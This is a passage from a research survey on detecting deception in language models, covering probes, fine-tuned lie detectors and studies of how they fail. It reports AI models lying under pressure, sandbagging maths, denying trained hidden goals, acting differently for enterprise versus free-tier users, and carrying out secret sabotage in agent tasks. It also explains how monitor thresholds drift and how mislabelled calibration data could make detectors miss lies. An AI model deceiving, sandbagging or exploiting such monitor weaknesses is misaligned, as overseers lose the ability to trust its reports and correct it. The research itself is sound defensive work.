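Perhaps detectors learn the wrong features because researchers often insert lies that the model would never have written. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this with the AI company Anthropic in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled truths and lies from eight model families, using 12 settings designed to make the models lie in their own words. As in MASK, they compared a model's neutral answer with its answer under pressure, such as a threat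 of shutdown or a user who was confidently wrong. GPT-5 then reviewed the contradictions with access to the correct answers.

The detectors were Gemma 3 models, rather than probes, fine-tuned to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. Half the kinds of lie were used for training and the rest were held out for testing. On the kinds used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the others it levelled off at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets didn't help with unfamiliar lies.

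Deception detectors may learn surface features of the lies they are trained on. Training on cases where a model falsely denied being able to handle ASCII art helped detectors with cases where it played chess badly on purpose. Both kinds of case involve a claim of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted transfer between kinds of lies better than their own categories of lying did. For example, a detector of sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, might learn to recognise agreement.

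They also doubt some of their labels. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels, it changed about a quarter of them, and 46% in one sycophancy setting. In another setting, the model chose an answer because it had a star next to it, then gave an explanation that didn't mention the star. The model may have had no access to the reason for its choice, in which case it wasn't lying and there was no deception to detect. Role-play may also temporarily change what a model believes. The gap between 0.95 and 0.75 therefore reflects both detector failures and cases that may not have been lies.

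### Choosing part of the activations

When a probe relies on the wrong features, the model's activations may still contain better ones. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained probes on role-playing scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading tasks, one where the model writes a report about its trade and one where it has to confirm or deny what it did. The ordinary probe had AUROCs of 0.606 on sandbagging, 0.706 on the reports and 0.874 on the confirm-or-deny task.

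Yoo and Skapars then described the activations by their principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. Each activation list *h* becomes a set of coordinates, one per component, so a researcher can train a probe on only some of them. They kept the first 100 components and searched for the combination that worked best on each test task, but still fitted the weights only to the role-playing examples. With an average of 8 to 15 components, AUROC reached 0.929 on the reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to what probes trained on those tasks achieved. The training examples therefore contained the useful information, but the ordinary probe relied on other components.

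Like Natarajan and colleagues' matched probes, this search used labels from the test tasks, so its result is an upper bound. To avoid using those labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component and judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that got the top rating in two runs. AUROC on the reports rose from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the search's result. On sandbagging it rose only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap.

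A language model that read examples of the components tended to describe those the ordinary probe relied on most as surface features of the role-playing scenarios. It described the components that transferred as more abstract versions of the same contrast. Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether the components influence what the probed model says.

### The wrong feature, or several kinds of deception?

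Detectors may fail on new kinds of deception for either of two reasons. The activations may contain a general sign of deception, but detectors may learn an artifact of their training data instead. If so, better training data could produce a detector that works on deception nobody has seen before. The other possibility is that a bluff, a flattering answer and a sandbagged test share no single internal pattern. Each new kind of deception may then need its own training examples, much as each new hiding method did in steganalysis.

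The shared-prompt test and the component search favour the first explanation, because in both cases similar or identical data yielded a better probe. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found support for both explanations. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one of five types of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, generally worked on the other four. But they scored about 0.55 on sycophancy, where a model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every one, including sycophancy.

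Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general direction exists alongside narrower ones. But a probe can detect several kinds of deception without finding a feature they share. Suppose factual lies move the activations one unit along a direction *u*₁, and sycophantic lies move them one unit along a perpendicular direction *u*₂. A probe with weights *w* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ gives both kinds of lie a score of 1 and honest answers a score of 0. A third kind of lie that moves the activations along a direction *u*₃, perpendicular to both, also gets a score of 0, so the probe misses it.

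Ying and colleagues' steering experiments, in which researchers add a direction to a model's activations and see how its output changes, leave this possibility open. Most of the narrow directions made a smaller model slightly more confident in correct answers, while the general direction made it slightly less confident. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of narrow ones, and that only the narrow ones affect what the model says.

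Sycophancy also seems unlikely to differ from other lies only because of how researchers built the dataset. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of Llama 70B but 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant, so something about the model's own representation had changed.

On balance, artifacts explain much of the failure on role-play and instructed lies, while sycophancy and sandbagging look more like separate problems. Two broader results don't settle this. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors improved with capability across 31 models, but those models lied because a prompt asked them to. The FIBS probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues worked on most of the models trained to deny a hidden goal, but did little better than guessing on one model that sandbagged in mathematics.

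A more decisive experiment would leave out one kind of deception, train a probe on the others, and compare it with a probe trained on the missing kind. Honest and deceptive examples would have to share prompts and be equally obedient and equally likely, so that neither probe could succeed by detecting a known artifact. The researchers would then repeat the comparison, adding more kinds of deception to the training set each time. If the gap in performance between the two probes shrank towards zero for every omitted kind, including sycophancy and sandbagging, deception would have a common form that earlier probes had missed. If the gap levelled off well above zero despite reliable labels, that would be strong evidence against a common form, at least one that this type of probe can detect. Hopkins and colleagues used a similar design, training on half their kinds of lie and testing on the other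 half, but their labels were too uncertain to show how much of the gap a better detector could close.

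## Do detectors get better or worse as models grow more capable?

A more capable model might be harder to catch because it lies more skilfully, or easier to catch because it represents its beliefs more clearly. Until recently there was little evidence either way. Cooney and colleagues point out that most tests of lie detectors had used Llama 3.3 70B or weaker models. Probes had done poorly in one evaluation of a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but we can't tell from a single model whether capability was the reason.

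Two studies from 2026 cover many more models, one published by the UK AI Security Institute in June and the other by FAR.AI in October. In both, detectors of instructed lies tend to work better on more capable models, but the two studies' results conflict for lies that a model learned in training.

### Lies told under instruction

Cooney and colleagues began with trivia questions that have one correct answer. They kept a question for a given model only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt, which suggests it knew the answer. Each model then answered each of its remaining questions twice, once with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a system prompt that led it to lie through pressure, role-play or a direct order. They used 64 prompts of each kind, and half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

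They ran this test on 31 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. For each model they trained three new detectors: a paired-instruction probe, a "Did-You-Lie" probe and a classifier of answer probabilities. The fourth detector was GPT-5.5 Pro, which judged the transcripts with the reasoning included. They measured capability with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, on which these models score from 9 to 54.

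To measure the trend they used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares each model's rank in capability with its rank in detection accuracy. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are *n* models without ties, the correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The correlation between a detector's performance and the model's capability is 1 if the detector always does better on a more capable model and 0 if the two are unrelated. The four detectors had correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, all statistically significant.

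A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the improvement, so the table averages the balanced accuracies that Cooney and colleagues published for the least capable, middle and most capable models.

| Detector | 10 least capable | 10 in the middle | 11 most capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired-instruction probe | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| "Did-You-Lie" probe | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Answer-probability classifier | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
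| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The classifier's middle figure covers only seven models, because the method needs answers produced without reasoning, and reasoning can't be turned off in three of the models. The classifier's accuracy didn't rise further among the most capable models. The "Did-You-Lie" probe deviated most from its overall trend. It scored 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the study, and 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 4B, a much smaller one.

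Much of the judge's improvement comes from its low scores on three weak models that write no reasoning before they answer. The judge scored 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B and about 0.60 on two Gemma 3 models, but averaged 0.91 on the other seven models in the least capable group. A judge that sees only a wrong answer to a trivia question can't easily tell a lie from a mistake. The trend is therefore partly due to newer models usually reasoning in writing.

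Training data that improves a probe on one model can make it worse on another. Cooney and colleagues also trained the paired-instruction probe on the more varied instruction pairs of Natarajan and colleagues. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.91 on DeepSeek-V3.2 but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B, and the median across all the models fell slightly.

Hopkins and colleagues found that simply asking a model whether a transcript contains a lie also tends to work better with larger models. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without special training, while Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80 depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question. Models did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. FAR.AI's *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* likewise reports stronger detectors from larger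 models.

These trends don't show that detectors get better at recognising deception itself. A more capable model probably also has a clearer representation of the instruction to lie, so a probe that had learned to recognise that instruction would improve too.

### Lies learned in training

A model trained to keep a secret can lie without being told to in its prompt. To study such lies, researchers use model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues doubted that existing organisms were really lying, partly because many are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when describing its own behaviour. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had never learned, the ordinary Llama model falsely said it had them 17.5% to 20% of the time. Two Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

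They therefore trained 13 organisms of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours. Some organisms silently assume the user is a woman, and others assume the user is a man. A "sandbagger" answers maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in other languages. The rest invent citations, praise Anthropic researchers uncritically, promote themselves or deflect requests that could harm animals. All of them deny the behaviour when asked.

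For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt that told the model to reason openly about its secret and then deny it in its answer. They collected responses to about 2,000 questions written for that behaviour, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They then trained the model to give the same responses without the system prompt.

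They also checked whether the beliefs influenced answers to new kinds of question. For example, they asked the gender organisms to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. On questions like this, the Qwen 3.6 organisms followed their learned assumption about gender 78% of the time, and the Qwen 3.5 organisms 60%. The sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems, some of them disguised as ordinary puzzles.

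The researchers tested the detectors by asking each organism about its hidden behaviour and about similar topics on which it had nothing to hide. For example, an organism that assumes the user is a woman lies when it denies knowing the user's gender, but is honest when it denies knowing the user's hair colour. The table compares the median results with the results for lies told under instruction.

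| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired-instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did-You-Lie" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answer-probability classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes ranked the organisms' answers about equally well, so the difference between 0.52 and 0.65 probably comes from their thresholds. The researchers had set each threshold to flag 1% of replies to ordinary requests, and the paired-instruction probe's threshold worked poorly on denials. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Resetting the threshold could then have recovered only about half of what the paired-instruction probe lost.

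The drop could have come from the fine-tuning or from the unfamiliar subject of the lies. To test which, Cooney and colleagues gave the original Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender organisms without fine-tuning it. The paired-instruction probe and the answer-probability classifier still did no better than guessing at their thresholds, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they had trouble with this kind of lie even when a prompt caused it. The "Did-You-Lie" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. This comparison covered only one kind of secret in one model.

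### The judge that read the reasoning

GPT-5.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, far above the other detectors, but its evidence was often close to a written confession. One organism wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing it, then denied it. The organisms reason like this because Cooney and colleagues trained them on such reasoning and discarded examples without it.

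They had a good reason to do so, since they needed evidence that the denials were lies and not reflexes. But it meant the test would inevitably favour a detector that reads reasoning. In general, researchers can show that a model believes the opposite of what it says only by using a method that reveals the belief, and this favours detectors that rely on similar evidence. The 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of how well the judge would do with a model that keeps a secret without writing about it, since the judge would have only the denial to go on.

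### A larger dataset and larger probes

Small training sets and simple probes could explain some of the earlier failures. To test this, Hollinsworth and colleagues built FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. About three quarters come from existing datasets, and to each of these they added a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a reply. The label depends on whether the reply is false, so admitting a lie counts as honest and falsely claiming to have lied counts as deceptive. A probe therefore can't succeed just by checking whether the original answer was false.

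Another 18% of the transcripts involve deception games, pressure or instructions to lie, or an assistant that has already behaved disreputably. The rest cover cases such as misreported tool results. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

They call a falsehood contextual if something earlier in the transcript shows that it is false. If a tool reports three failed tests and the agent says all the tests passed, the agent's report is false whichever model wrote it. FIBS consists of contextual falsehoods and contradictions of well-known facts, so researchers can feed the same labelled transcripts to any competent model and record its activations.

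They compared four probe designs, each of which reads six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth:

- The linear ensemble fits an ordinary linear probe to a single token at each layer and averages the scores.
- The MLP ensemble replaces each linear probe with a small neural network that has one hidden layer of 256 units.
- The covariance probe reads every token in the final exchange. It compresses the activations at each token *t* into a list of 64 numbers, *g*ₜ, and computes both their average *ḡ* and their covariance, *C* = (1/*n*)Σ(*g*ₜ − *ḡ*)(*g*ₜ − *ḡ*)ᵀ, where *n* is the number of tokens. The covariance shows which of the 64 numbers rise and fall together from token to token, a pattern that the average alone would lose.
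- The axial probe is a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. It repeatedly combines information across tokens and then across layers.

For Qwen3.5-397B, a model with 397 billion parameters, the linear ensemble has about 25,000 adjustable numbers, the covariance probe 3.2 million and the axial probe 7.3 million.

To score a response, the researchers usually add a question about it and fill in the model's answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They then subtract the probe's score for the truthful answer from its score for the lie. This should cancel out features that raise both scores equally, such as the sarcastic tone that misled the probes in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

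### Agents with a secret task

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on nine models working as agents. Five were Qwen 3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, three were Nemotron-3 models, and the largest was Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In 14 scenarios from the sabotage benchmark SHADE-Arena, each agent made 25 honest runs and 25 runs in which its system prompt also gave it a secret task. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, while the secret task is to send $5,000 to someone else.

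After each step, the probe scored the agent's inserted reply to the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Another model marked the step where the agent began its secret task. That step and all later ones counted as deceptive, while earlier steps and all honest runs counted as honest.

The agents in this test were again following instructions, but a probe that detected only the instruction would also flag the steps taken before the secret task began, which count as honest. For Qwen3.5-397B, the honest examples were 5,875 of these steps and 11,021 steps from honest runs. A probe that perfectly recognised the instruction and nothing else would have an AUROC of (11,021 + 0.5 × 5,875)/16,896, or about 0.83. The best probes in the study reached 0.987, so they probably detected something that changed when the sabotage began. They could still have combined the instruction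 with signs of how far the run had progressed.

The strongest monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning had an AUROC of 0.977. The difference is larger at a strict threshold of 1% false positives, where the covariance probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the deceptive steps than a monitor running on Kimi K3. The researchers set these thresholds on the test data, which a company monitoring live agents couldn't do. Some commercial models might also have been stronger monitors if their providers hadn't blocked part of the requests.

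Increasing the number of training transcripts from 39,000 to the full 152,980 raised the average AUROC for all 12 combinations of probe and model tested, and the gain was clearly above zero in nine of them. The MLP ensemble on Kimi K3 gained 0.175. The axial probe on Qwen3.5-397B gained only 0.010, but that rise from 0.97 to 0.98 removed a third of its remaining ranking errors. The number of families the transcripts came from mattered less. With 39,000 transcripts, using all 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

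Every probe did much worse on the smallest model in each family than on the larger ones. The wording of the question also mattered more on small models, changing a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B but by no more than 0.06 on the larger Qwen models. However, Qwen3.5-2B was bad at sabotage and started its secret task in only 66 of 206 runs. A model that barely follows what it is doing may also be barely aware that it did something wrong, so the probe would have less to detect.

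On most of the larger models, the four designs scored within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear ensemble had an AUROC of 0.89 and the MLP ensemble 0.94, while the covariance and axial probes both reached 0.98. The gap was wider on BashArena, a collection of system administration tasks, where the two simpler designs scored between 0.73 and 0.85 and the other two between 0.97 and 0.99.

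Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain the linear ensemble's result. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose its training settings on Qwen3.5-397B, but those settings were also the best of the 16 they tried on Kimi K3. Different settings would probably have helped the MLP ensemble somewhat. Kimi K3 is the largest model in the study and the only one from its family, so its size or its design could be responsible. Size alone isn't a convincing explanation, because the linear ensemble caught more deceptive steps at a 1% false positive rate than any other detector on the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3 Ultra.

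Most FIBS transcripts are simple and artificial compared with the real work agents do. In November 2026, FAR.AI released *SynthDeception*, a synthetic dataset of more realistic agent scenarios from several fields. FAR.AI uses it to train new probes and to examine how FIBS probes perform as models scale.

### Lies that leave no evidence in the text

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on falsehoods that a reader can't identify from the transcript. They found exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then told the model that the answer key gave a different answer, and kept the cases where it switched without mentioning the key. Such a model would be lying if it said, when asked, that it would have given the same answer without the key.

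The axial probe caught 53% to 97% of these lies and wrongly flagged at most 7% of honest answers on all but the two models with the fewest active parameters (those used to process each token). The threshold came from FIBS, not from the exam questions. On those two models, the axial and covariance probes wrongly flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers. From Qwen3.5-9B up, the model's own probabilities of admitting or denying the lie ranked the cases about as well as the axial probe did.

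In another test, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions. A judge from outside China kept only the clearly truthful and clearly deceptive answers, excluding 81% to 92% of each model's answers. All four probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, but thresholds set on FIBS didn't always work. On Kimi K3, the covariance and axial probes caught every deceptive answer without flagging an honest one, while the MLP ensemble caught 43% of the deceptive answers and the linear ensemble 17%. Both ensembles still generally ranked deceptive answers above truthful ones, but most of the deceptive answers scored below the threshold.

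For the hidden-goal test, the researchers used seven of the Qwen 3.6 organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained and added an eighth, which promotes Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips. Each organism denied its own secret and the secrets of the others, so similar denials could be either lies or honest answers. The researchers removed the reasoning from the transcripts before running the axial probe on them.

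| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Lies caught at a 2% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 0.997 | 94% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% |
| Praises Anthropic researchers uncritically | 0.91 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% |
| Answers maths questions wrongly | 0.63 | 5% |

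Five of the axial probe's eight AUROCs are between 0.904 and 0.997, but at a 2% false positive rate it caught a median of only 40% of the lies. The organisms' answer probabilities did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91 and 39% of lies caught. On the two gender organisms, the answer probabilities had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.97, well above the probe's, so the probe must have missed information that was available in the model.

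### The sandbagger and the two-faced salesman

Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the sandbagger may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked. It tended to reason that it was trained to underperform, whereas the gender organisms reasoned that they knew the user's gender. The researchers also tried an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle had an AUROC of 0.80 on the sandbagger, its lowest score on any organism, and caught only 6% of the lies.

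When they then inserted an earlier exchange in which the sandbagger had answered a maths question wrongly, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this as evidence that the probe works once the model has its behaviour in mind. But the wrong answer also puts evidence of sandbagging into the transcript, which makes the denial more like the contextual falsehoods in FIBS. The test included only denials where a monitor had found the secret in the model's original reasoning, so the model could state the secret even though the probe didn't detect it. It remains unclear whether the model held no belief or the probe missed it.

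The Bird Labs organism shows another way a detector can miss a hidden goal. It recommends Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers about chips when its system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, and in none when the prompt describes a free-tier user. It denies having a hidden goal in both cases. With the threshold from the enterprise case, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of those to free-tier users.

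The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona has no hidden goal, so its denial may be honest. That would make the probe correct, but an auditor who spoke only to the free-tier persona would learn nothing about how the model treats enterprise customers.

### Why the two studies disagree

The headline results on trained lies differ partly because they use different measures. The "Did-You-Lie" probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65, while the FIBS probes had AUROCs above 0.90 on most organisms. At a 2% false positive rate, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of lies, which corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about (0.40 + 0.98)/2 = 0.69, not far above 0.65. The axial probe also had the easier task, since its threshold came from the same organism's honest answers.

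Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the two probes more directly on the seven organisms that both studies included, using AUROC and similar control questions. The median AUROC was 0.75 for the "Did-You-Lie" probe and 0.94 for the axial probe. The axial probe scored about 0.17 higher on the four organisms with secret agendas or invented citations, 0.12 higher on the gender organisms, and slightly lower on the sandbagger.

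Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Probe design explains about half of the gap between the studies if we take the best layer, and all of it if we take the worst. The remaining difference, at most about 0.11, could come from the training data, which is far more varied in FIBS than the trivia about cities that Cooney and colleagues used for their probe. It could also come from the studies' different questions and honest comparison answers, or from the organisms tested, since Cooney and colleagues averaged over Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 organisms while the FIBS study used only Qwen 3.6. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time.

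The organisms' written reasoning may also have contributed. The axial probe's 0.94 comes from transcripts that include this reasoning, which often states the secret. When the reasoning was removed and a follow-up question added, the probe's average on the gender organisms fell from 0.95 to 0.82, though it hardly changed on the four organisms where its lead had been largest. But the "Did-You-Lie" test also let the model reason before answering yes or no, so the probe wasn't the only method that reasoning helped.

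The two studies therefore disagree less than they first appear to. The FIBS study gives good reason to think that the earlier probes missed useful information, but it doesn't overturn Cooney and colleagues' conclusion that a detector can do well on instructed lies and much worse on trained ones. Both studies also rely on model organisms whose reasoning reveals their secrets. They test trained lies only on models with 27 billion parameters, so they can't show whether these lies become easier or harder to detect as models grow.

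### A new detector for every model

Both studies refitted their probes for every model, and even for every model organism. Their results therefore show that the same method of fitting probes often works better on a more capable model, but they don't show that a detector left unchanged would keep working on newer models.

FIBS makes refitting easier because its labels don't depend on the model that reads the transcripts. The training settings chosen on Qwen3.5-397B were also the best or second best in seven of eight cases on Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra. A developer could therefore train a new probe soon after finishing a new model, without first having to make that model lie. But nearly all of the transcripts were written by other models, and only 5.5% contain reasoning, so they may become less representative as models change.

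A probe trained on one model may not work on another. The Qwen 3.5 models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters both have activation lists of 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe's weights from one would fit the other. But the two models learned their activations separately, so the same direction may not mean the same thing in both.

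## Does a detector survive ordinary changes to its model and inputs?

A company may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, fine-tune it for a customer or replace it with a new version, all without updating its detector. Users may also start sending the model much longer documents. These changes can make the detector fail even though they aren't aimed at it, unlike training that rewards a model for passing the detector. Steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages in files such as images, has a similar problem called cover-source mismatch, in which a detector can fail on files from a different source than the ones it was trained on.

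### A shift and a turn

Suppose a model has only two activations, *x* and *y*. Honest responses cluster tightly around (0, 0) and deceptive ones around (2, 0). A probe that flags a response as deceptive when *x* is greater than 1 classifies every response correctly.

An update then moves both groups left by 1.5, to (−1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0). Deceptive responses still score higher than honest ones, so AUROC is still 1, but the probe no longer flags anything. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 fixes this.

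Another update might leave the honest group in place but rotate the difference between the groups by 90 degrees, so that the deceptive responses cluster around (0, 2). The two groups would then have the same values of *x*, so the frozen probe would do no better than chance. A refitted probe would use *y* instead and again make no mistakes.

Smaller turns do much less damage. After a turn of *θ* degrees, the distance between the groups along *x* is 2 cos *θ*. If *x* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, AUROC falls from 0.998 to 0.993 after a turn of 30 degrees, and to 0.92 after 60 degrees. Detection at the fixed threshold falls further. After 60 degrees, the deceptive group is centred on the threshold, *x* = 1, so the probe misses half of it.

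*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured such turns in real models. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat assistant and a model trained on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

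A probe that survives an update may still be responding to something other than what it was built to detect. Tsatsos's probes also flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were responding partly to alarming language.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan tested frozen probes on 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update. The probes came from two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and each read one of six layers. Some updates only compressed the model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it to follow instructions, behave safely or remove personal information from text.

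The probes' AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of compression cases and 43% to 54% of fine-tuning cases. It fell below 0.70 in none of the 840 compression cases but in about 14% of the fine-tuning cases. Compression keeps the model's weights close to their original values, so the activations hardly change, whereas fine-tuning can move the weights further. Fine-tuning an already compressed model degraded the probes most.

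The probes also differed greatly from one another. The table averages over all the updates.

| What the probe detects | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Requests a model should refuse | 7.9% | 0% |

Safety training hardly affected the probe for requests a model should refuse, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it. The personal-information probe was the weakest to begin with, and some of the updates specifically changed how the model handles such information. Duan also suggests that personal details may lie along directions in which activations vary little, and that fine-tuning could shift these directions more easily.

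The high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of cases it caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points.

None of the four probes was designed to detect deception, so we can't tell from the benchmark whether a deception probe would be as fragile as the first row of the table or as stable as the last. The 2,520 combinations also come from only two small models and twelve kinds of update, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

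### When only the threshold fails

The rise in false positives from about 1% to 15% was the worst of 18 cases that Shire and Kim tested on public models with up to 9 billion parameters. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by at least half in one. None of the 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's AUROC criteria.

The case in which the false-alarm rate fell is the more dangerous failure, and it closely resembles the leftward shift in the two-dimensional example. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator who watched only false alarms might have thought the probe had improved.

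A small shift in scores can greatly change the false positive rate because a strict threshold lies in the thin tail of the harmless scores. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises every score by one standard deviation increases the share flagged to 9.2%, or to 13.5% if it also widens the spread by a fifth. An update that lowers every score by one standard deviation reduces the share to 0.04%. In Shire and Kim's second set of updates, changes in the average and spread accounted for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases.

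A short fine-tuning run can throw off a detector's thresholds more than a longer one. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on three datasets, the thresholds were furthest off after 25 training steps, the shortest run they tried, and closer after 100 or 400. Fine-tuning on safety data also moved the thresholds much further than fine-tuning on general instructions did.

The remedy is to reset the threshold using a stored set of harmless prompts. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee that the probe catches as many harmful prompts as before.

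Resetting the threshold also depends on the stored prompts being harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a target of flagging 1% of them, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. When ten of the prompts were harmful and chosen for their high scores, the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts at the new threshold. For a deception detector, a few convincing lies mislabelled as honest could similarly raise the threshold and cause the detector to miss other lies.

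### Mapping new activations to old ones

A new threshold can't undo a 90-degree turn, but a developer who still has the old model can often reverse the turn without any labels. The developer runs the same prompts through both models and records the old activations *h*ᵢ and the new activations *h*′ᵢ for each prompt *i*. One method then looks for the matrix *A* that minimises

Σ |*Ah*′ᵢ − *h*ᵢ|²,

so that *A* turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The frozen probe scores *Ah*′ in place of *h*′. In the two-dimensional example, *A* would turn the deceptive group from (0, 2) back to (2, 0).

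Duan tried this kind of realignment on 216 combinations. Of these, 111 had degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired them all. The standard was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUROC or bring it above 0.70, but the results were often much better. The personal-information probes, which scored 0.855 before the updates, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861. When Duan shuffled the pairs, so that the old and new activations came from different prompts, the probes got worse.

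But realignment doesn't reliably restore the threshold. Shire and Kim tried two ways of fitting the map in 27 cases. The false positive rate stayed more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases with one method, and in 13 with the other, which allows only rotations and reflections. A developer who realigns a probe should still check its threshold on harmless prompts.

Longer training can move activations further. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that the accuracy of frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps in all three runs. A map fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations restored their accuracy, again without labels. Rotation alone recovered about half the loss, so training had also stretched or mixed some directions. The models were very small, and the probes detected simple facts about a text.

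In another of Dingeto's experiments, even refitted probes failed. Extra training had made certain words easy to read from the activations of a 160-million-parameter model, and new probes for these words had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99. After 2,000 steps of ordinary training alone, newly fitted probes reached only 0.79 to 0.81, barely above those for a model that had never had the extra training. Developers who train a model to make its internal state easier to read may have to continue that training through every later update.

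### Longer inputs

A probe can also fail when the model stays the same. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. In some tests, they put the harmful request before, after or within enough computer code to make a prompt of close to a million tokens.

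| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
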